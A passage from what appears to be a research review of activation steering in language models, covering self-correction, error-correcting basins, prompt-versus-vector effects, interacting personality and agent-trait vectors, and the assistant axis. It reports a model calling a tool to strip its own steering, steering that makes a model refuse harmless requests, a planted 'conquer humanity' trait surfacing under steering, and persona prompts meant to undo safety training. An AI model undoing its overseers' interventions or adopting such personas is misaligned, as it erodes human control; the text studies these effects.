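A restart might mean that the model detects the disturbance in its activations, or only that it reacts to the off-topic text it has already written. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the unsteered model continue them as its own. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections improved the answer. With steering on, the model corrected itself in only 2–3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of those corrections improved the answer.

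The off-topic text is therefore enough to set off a restart. Steering made restarts rarer and less successful, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were reacting to the steering itself.

After a correction, the model stays on topic even with the vector still active. This might simply be because on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely. To test this in another control, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 recoveries and compared the model's own text after the correction with a steered continuation of a clean, on-topic passage of the same length.

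| Condition, all with steering on | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No preceding text | 8.7 |
| Continuing a clean on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a correction | 54.5 |

The clean passage accounts for about half of the improvement. To explain the rest, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own corrective wording may be a stronger context than a generic passage, or that self-correction may engage other internal mechanisms. Selection could also explain some of it. They count a recovery only if the last attempt is better than the first, so they selected the corrections for success but not the continuations of the clean passages.

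They also searched for latents involved in restarts. They paired the model's unsteered answers with the right questions and then with the wrong ones, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between the two sets. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the share of answers with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. When they removed random latents with similar activity instead, the share was 7.9%. Each of the first two conditions had almost 5,000 answers, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

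Still, three quarters of the restarts occurred without these latents, and the latents don't form a simple detector of off-topic text. Some were more active when the answer matched the question, and removing only those also reduced recoveries. A test on 20 new questions adds little evidence, because zeroing all 26 latents lowered the recovery rate only from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 answers to 9.

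A model may also act against steering without mentioning it in its answer. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B could call a tool that removed the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under negative steering at full strength, 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under random directions. The 35% is far above the 7.4% of answers in which Llama-3.3-70B made spoken restarts. But the result doesn't establish that the model detects the vector, because negative steering may simply make a model more likely to call any tool that offers a reset.

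### Corrections that leave no trace in the text

Later layers can shrink a disturbance before it reaches the output. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They took an activation from ordinary text, rotated it through a full circle without changing its length, and passed every point on the circle through one or more layers. Points near the original activation ended up relatively close together, while points between two natural activations spread apart. They call the regions where points are drawn together "basins".

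On this account, a push that leaves the activation inside its basin has little effect because the layers pull it back, and steering works when the push moves the activation into another basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. Moving the activation at a single token position into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. In Raj's free-answer test, steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal, possibly because some pushes were too weak or too poorly aimed to cross the boundary.

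Basins could make a default trait hard to leave. When Finlayson and colleagues compared languages, the English basin covered a much wider range of directions than the Chinese or Greek one. They didn't test dispositions, so we don't know whether patience or empathy has a similarly wide basin. Bigelow and colleagues measured smooth curves for personas, with no sudden jump at small coefficients, but averaging over many questions can hide jumps that occur at different strengths.

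This kind of correction acts on disturbances in general, including artificial activations that carry no trait. If it keeps the gain small, that would mean the push was too weak to leave the region, not that training had protected that particular trait.

### When the prompt outweighs the vector

Text in the prompt can also hide the effect of steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explained each answer. Frising and Balcells then gave the model these explanations as character descriptions, recorded its activations on ten ordinary questions, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

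The directions worked well as probes, which measure a trait from the activations without changing them. They cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of every trait, especially in the middle and later layers.

Frising and Balcells steered with coefficients from −0.4 to 0.4, since stronger steering produced gibberish. The model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from ten, half extraverted and half introverted. The best vector moved its choices steadily from one extreme to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements at every coefficient. The researchers saw little effect on open answers, such as an account of a difficult decision, though they read these answers without scoring them.

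A good probe can be a poor steering vector because predicting a trait differs from changing it. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the trait level plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives the trait level exactly, so regression finds the direction (1, −1). But when the trait rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also changes the second entry, which has nothing to do with the trait. Taking the difference between the average activations of high-trait and low-trait examples would find the direction (1, 0), if the noise averages out.

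Frising and Balcells suggest a hierarchy in which instructions dominate steering vectors, but their result could also arise without one. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, examples in the prompt and steering both add to the log-odds of a behaviour. If a character description works in the same way and adds 6, a steering push of −2 lowers the probability of an extraverted answer only from 99.8% to 98%. Without the description, the same push would lower it from 50% to 12%. The vector changes the logits equally in both cases, but a count of chosen statements would barely change in the first. An opposing prompt can therefore make a trait look resistant to steering by moving the probability close to 0% or 100%.

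Bigelow and colleagues also used the formula to predict how many examples of a persona would tip the model towards it. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\alpha + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

With $b = -4$, $a = \gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, an unsteered model needs 16 examples. A steering coefficient of 2 reduces the number to 4, and a coefficient of −2 raises it to 36. The correlation between predicted and observed tipping points was 0.97. The experiments used examples of yes/no answers, so applying the formula to character descriptions is an extrapolation.

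Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) give a direct counterexample to the hierarchy in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. They steered three models towards one programming language or library while prompting for a competing one. The vector often competed with the request or overrode it. Steering worked better towards common choices, such as Python and NumPy, than towards rarer ones, such as Boost and CuPy. This also fits the additive account, since a rare choice starts with lower log-odds and needs a stronger push.

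Rahman and colleagues added a difference of averages to every token at a layer selected for its effect, while Frising and Balcells added a regression direction only at the last token of the input. The character description stayed available to the model throughout the answer, so Frising and Balcells's test favoured the prompt. Rahman and colleagues also steered the choice of programming language, which is not a personality trait, and strong steering made some of the code repetitive or incomplete. Even so, the override that Frising and Balcells saw may depend as much on the strength and placement of their vectors as on any priority the model gives to instructions.

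An instruction meant to counter the steering had a more limited effect. McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction did not prevent the vector from derailing answers in the first place, since first attempts scored about the same with or without it.

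### Three meanings of resistance

Researchers use "resistance" for refusal to supply examples, correction during an answer, and instructions that outweigh the vector. Each calls for a different check.

| What happens | When | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to supply examples | Before a vector exists | Count the positive examples that remain and report how strongly they show the trait |
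| The model corrects itself | After steering has affected the answer | Score the beginning and end of each answer separately |
| Instructions outweigh the vector | Throughout the answer | Repeat the test with a neutral prompt and compare the changes in logits |

If a model refuses to supply examples, the vector's effect is unknown, and a researcher shouldn't record it as a gain of zero. If instructions outweigh a vector, the same vector may work normally under another prompt. Tan and colleagues found that the vectors for many question sets kept much of their effect on the logits when the prompt called for the opposite behaviour. Correction during the answer is the only one of these three cases in which the model reverses a change that steering has already produced, and the evidence for it comes mainly from off-topic steering in one large model.

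## Steering several traits, and the default persona behind them

Most of the experiments so far steered one trait and measured that same trait. Steering two traits together, or steering one and measuring another, tests whether a model's traits are separate. If they are, applying two vectors should produce both traits, and steering towards nervousness should not change how careless the model is. If the traits are parts of one default persona, steering any of them should change the others.

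### What happened to 171 pairs

Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards every pair of their 19 generic traits. They added both vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with the highest score it reached when steered alone.

| Outcome | Definition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points | 64 |
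| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50, and the other falls by more than 20 points | 67 |
| Destructive | Both traits fall by more than 20 points | 40 |

The outcomes differed sharply between traits that the model shows by default (natural) and traits that steering amplifies (steerable).

| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average combined score, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
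| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

Both traits were steerable in all 40 destructive pairs. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, meaning that a natural trait may suppress its partner but the two never collapse together.

The labels don't quite follow the definitions. Every pair has a label, but a pair fits none of the definitions if neither trait falls by more than 20 points and one stays below 50. Many such pairs are probably labelled constructive. The two scores in a constructive pair should add up to at least 100, and without the three natural pairs, these totals average only 103. If every pair met the definition, nearly all the traits would have to score almost exactly 50. More likely, some of these pairs include a trait that steering alone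 had never raised very far.

### Do defaults act as anchors?

The 51 pairs with a natural trait look like a lot of evidence, but they all depend on the same three traits. Judging by the examples that Zeng and colleagues give, these are agreeableness, conscientiousness and loquacity. A fairer test asks how often three traits picked at random would avoid all 40 destructive pairs. Nine traits form only 36 pairs, so the destructive pairs must involve at least ten traits, leaving at most nine of the 19 untouched. The chance of picking three untouched traits is therefore at most

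$$\binom{9}{3}\Big/\binom{19}{3} = \frac{84}{969} \approx 9\%$$

If the natural traits are the only untouched ones, the probability of this pattern arising by chance is 1 in 969. The pattern is unlikely to be luck, but it is much weaker evidence than 51 independent successes would be.

Excessive steering could also explain many of the collapses. Two vectors of length $L$ with cosine similarity $c$ add up to a push of length

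$$\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert = L\sqrt{2+2c}$$

The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.24 in destructive pairs, 0.13 in constructive pairs and −0.02 in dominant ones. If the two vectors are equally long, the combined push is 1.57, 1.50 and 1.40 times as long as a single vector, respectively. Bas and Novak found that trait scores fall when a push is too strong, and the destructive pairs had slightly stronger pushes on average than the other two groups.

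Some of the destructive pairs, such as anger with evil and evil with sarcasm, are hard to explain as conflicts because the traits hardly contradict each other. The combined vector may have been too long. If two vectors pointed in exactly the same direction, adding both would be like using one of them at a coefficient of 5, twice the highest value that Zeng and colleagues tried on single traits. They could have checked for this by shortening the combined vector to the length of a single trait's vector, or by pairing each trait with a random vector. They have only one result for each pair, so the effect of chance is also unknown.

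The comparison may exaggerate the losses. If a trait scored highest at another layer or a lower coefficient, its score would be lower at layer 20 and a coefficient of 2.5 even if it were steered alone. This would affect steerable traits most, because their scores depend more on the settings.

The limited scale can also make a default look like an anchor. Suppose interference lowers the logit of each trait in a pair by 1.5. A natural trait with a logit of 3 falls from 95% to 82%, which is within the 20-point limit, while a steerable trait raised to a logit of 1 by its vector falls from 73% to 38%. Steering towards the natural trait may also raise its logit without visibly changing its score, so interference would lower the score even less. Loquacity scores can also stay high because damaged text can still be long.

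### Five agent traits, one change in behaviour

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) looked for separate traits in an AI agent. The agent used Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, and could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap ran it on 50 scenarios without steering and under each of 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

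The five target traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (here, readiness to take risks) and deference. For each, Yap trained a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder latents to distinguish high-trait from low-trait prompts, then converted the probe's weights into a direction in the residual stream.

The table gives the effect of each vector at a coefficient of 2. Effects are measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 usually count as large.

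| Vector | Autonomy: asks no question | Tool use: other tool calls | Persistence: number of turns | Risk: share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

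All five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user questions, even the deference vector, which should have made it ask more. No vector had its largest effect on its own trait alone. Yap concludes that the five traits share one "agency axis", a general tendency to act instead of deferring to the user.

The autonomy measure makes this tendency look more general than it is. It counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks a question, even if it does nothing. The two largest values, both 1.29, come from the vectors for persistence and risk calibration, which mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. The deference score is the autonomy score reversed, so it adds no independent evidence.

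The autonomy vector gives better evidence. Questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, while other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The vectors for tool use and deference also raised the number of other calls, so three of the five vectors made the model more active. However, all 35 steered conditions used trait vectors, so there was no control with a random vector. Questions made up 78% of the unsteered model's tool calls, and many kinds of disturbance might break such a strong habit.

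Steering for persistence failed at every strength. The best result was a modest reduction in questions at a coefficient of 1 (d = −0.45, p = 0.056), far from Yap's threshold of 0.0014, which allowed for 35 comparisons. At a coefficient of 2, the vector reduced the number of turns, when it should have increased it. The persistence probe was also the least accurate of the five, so the vector may have been poor. But an accurate probe didn't guarantee that steering would work. The probes for risk calibration and tool use were equally accurate at the same layer, yet only the tool-use vector led the model to take other actions.

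The successful vectors seem to make the model ask less, but they differ in what it does instead. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, compared with none without steering. With the tool-use vector at a coefficient of 3, 88% of calls were web searches.

### Why the angle between vectors predicts so little

Yap's vectors hardly overlapped. The highest cosine similarity between any two was 0.086, although most were at different layers, which makes the comparison difficult to interpret. Vectors at right angles can still change the same behaviour. For a small push along the vector for trait $i$, the change in the logit difference $m_j$ of trait $j$ is approximately

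$$\Delta m_j \approx \alpha\, g_j\cdot v_i$$

where $g_j$ records how much $m_j$ changes per unit of change in each dimension of the activation. The vector for trait $j$ doesn't appear in the formula. If $v_i$ is (1, 0), $v_j$ is (0, 1) and $g_j$ is (1, 1), the two vectors are at right angles but raise trait $j$ equally.

Raj measured how well the angle between two vectors predicts this spill-over. He steered four models towards each of his seven behaviours and measured the other six, at seven depths, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Every push was 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer. The rank correlation between the vectors' cosine similarity and the spill-over averaged 0.29, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37 across models.

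The relationship is weak but real. When Raj reassigned the seven behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways, only the true assignment gave a correlation that strong. The correlation mainly reflects whether the other behaviour rises or falls. With the signs ignored, it was only 0.04, so a larger overlap didn't mean a larger effect.

Cosine similarity can't capture all of the effect, because it is the same whichever trait is steered, while steering towards sycophancy may change refusal more than steering towards refusal changes sycophancy. Raj also measured spill-over in probabilities, so behaviours that started near 0% or 100% had little room to change. The average spill-over was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the network and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In three of the four models, the best layers for steering were near 42%, so the layers that give the most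 control may also cause the most side effects.

Feng and colleagues interpret a similar side effect as small. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards nervousness at a coefficient of 2, carelessness rose by 15.4 points, 18% as much as nervousness did. On the logit scale, however, carelessness rose by about 2.0 and nervousness by about 5.3, so the side effect was almost 40% as large as the intended effect.

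### What the Big Five directions share

Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each pair of their five personality directions. Neuroticism had negative similarities with the other four, from −0.41 to −0.55, while every other pair was positive. Extraversion and openness were the most similar, at 0.68, and extraversion and conscientiousness were almost unrelated, at 0.04.

The five vectors therefore share a large common component. Once the neuroticism vector is reversed, a single direction can account for about 52% of their combined squared length, compared with only 20% if the five were at right angles to one another. Yap points out that psychologists sometimes find a similar general factor in people's questionnaire answers. In language models, the common component might represent a pleasant, well-adjusted manner, or only a difference between the texts that supplied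 the high-trait and low-trait examples.

When Bhandari and colleagues removed the overlap by forcing the five directions to be at right angles, the traits interfered less, but steering became substantially weaker. They suggest that this moves the vectors away from the activations the model normally produces. A later paper, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), also found that the Big Five directions depend on one another. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, that paper showed that making directions geometrically independent doesn't guarantee independent effects on behaviour. The formula for spill-over explains how steering along one direction can still affect other traits.

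Frising and Balcells found less overlap between their Big Five directions. This may be partly because they used regression, whereas a difference of averages keeps everything that tends to accompany the trait. They left open whether personality consists of several independent factors or one shared structure with small deviations.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* scores characters on Carl Jung's eight functions (thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extroverted form), without endorsing the theory behind them. The paper extracts a joint vector from characters that score high on two functions, then tries to rebuild it from the two single vectors. The part that could not be rebuilt averaged 0.38 of the joint vector's length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B-IT. The single vectors captured most of the joint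 ones, but nobody has tested whether the rebuilt vectors steer as well as the joint ones.

Vectors for unrelated functions also rebuilt part of the joint vectors, leaving residuals of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, whereas a random vector would leave almost 1. All the functions must therefore share a component, but it may have little to do with personality. Part of it could be a readiness to agree, because the questionnaire weights agreement with positive statements at 0.7 and disagreement with negative ones at 0.3. A character who fully agrees with everything therefore scores 70 out of 100 on every function, and one who fully disagrees with everything scores 30.

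*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) suggests that such sharing may be stronger in self-descriptions than in behaviour. Without the components shared with other kinds of self-report, steering for risk dispositions kept only 7% of its effect, and steering for Big Five profiles kept 33%. By contrast, two kinds of vector that changed risk-taking behaviour kept 92% of their effect when each lost its overlap with the other. A common direction in questionnaire answers therefore doesn't show that behaviour has a common cause.

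### One behaviour can bring out another

Traits might also be linked because the model has learned that they belong to the same character. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such links on purpose by training Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Another studies quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and a third loves owls and acacia trees.

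The documents alone didn't make the model show either habit. Hahm and colleagues then steered it towards one habit and measured the other. Steering towards the rubber-duck style led the model to discourage friendships in up to 70% of answers. The corresponding figures were 90% for conquering humanity and 60% for acacia trees. The same steering produced none of these side effects in a model that hadn't been given the documents.

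Overlap between the vectors didn't fully explain the effect. After the researchers removed the second habit's direction from the first habit's vector, the second habit still appeared in up to 70% of answers for acacia trees, 80% for conquest and 60% for friendships. These are the best results from a search over layers and coefficients, probably based on ten answers each, and the effect occurred only in limited ranges. The experiment shows that a learned association can link two traits without a shared direction, but it doesn't measure how many traits in ordinary models are linked this way.

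The links were fairly specific and could form chains. Fine-tuning the model on a similar behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, brought out the linked habit in at most 10% of answers. When one set of documents linked habits A and B, and another linked B and C, fine-tuning on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of answers. Hahm and colleagues relate their results to Marks, Lindsey and Olah's hypothesis that strengthening one behaviour selects a persona from those learned in pretraining and also brings out that persona's other behaviours.

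### The assistant axis

The default Assistant is the persona that matters most for steering. To find out how it relates to other personas, Lu and colleagues had several open models play hundreds of characters and recorded the average activations for each one. The direction along which the characters differed most ran from roles close to the models' default behaviour, such as consultant, to fantastical ones, such as ghost. Lu and colleagues call it the assistant axis.

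Steering towards the Assistant end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. Steering away made the models more willing to identify as someone or something else, and very strong steering in that direction often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Lu and colleagues also kept the activations from drifting too far from the Assistant end. This made behaviour more stable in emotional conversations and against prompts that assign the model a persona and are meant to undo its safety training.

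The axis also existed in pretrained models, where it favoured helpful human roles such as coaches. Post-training therefore didn't create the whole direction, but it may have set the model's usual position along it.

### One default or one full scale?

The assistant axis may explain natural traits. Patience, empathy and resourcefulness may all be part of the Assistant persona, so a vector for any of them would push the model towards a persona it has already adopted. Zeng and colleagues present their natural traits as a wider version of Lu and colleagues' finding. Two results fit this explanation. The default activations lie near "calm" and "methodical", and the same six clinician traits and all nine agentic traits were natural in both surveyed models. But Zeng and colleagues didn't measure where their 53 vectors lie along the assistant axis.

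The rival view is that natural traits share only their high unsteered scores. A trait near the top of its scale can't gain much and is hard to displace, whatever direction represents it. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, unsteered scores ranged from 64 to 90, and no function rose by more than 10.8 points, while many fell by much more. Both views predict this result, and both predict that natural traits will survive when two are steered together.

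The two explanations imply different results when a researcher steers a natural trait down. If the traits are facets of one persona, lowering patience should also lower empathy and trustworthiness. If the traits have in common only that their scores are already near the top of the scale, the other scores needn't change. The closest evidence is the nervousness experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which steering the model away from calm also made it more careless, and therefore less dependable. Carelessness had already risen from 2.8 to 10.5 at a coefficient of 1, so damage from the strongest steering can't explain the whole effect. However, the experiment covers only this pair of traits in one model.

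A better experiment would steer against each natural trait in turn and record the changes in all the others on the logit scale. To control for general damage, it would also measure a default habit unrelated to being a good assistant, such as writing in complete sentences. If empathy, patience and trustworthiness fell together while the sentences stayed complete, the result would strongly support the persona account. Repeating the test after removing the assistant axis from each vector would show whether the effect depends on that direction, although the links that Hahm and colleagues created survived a similar removal.
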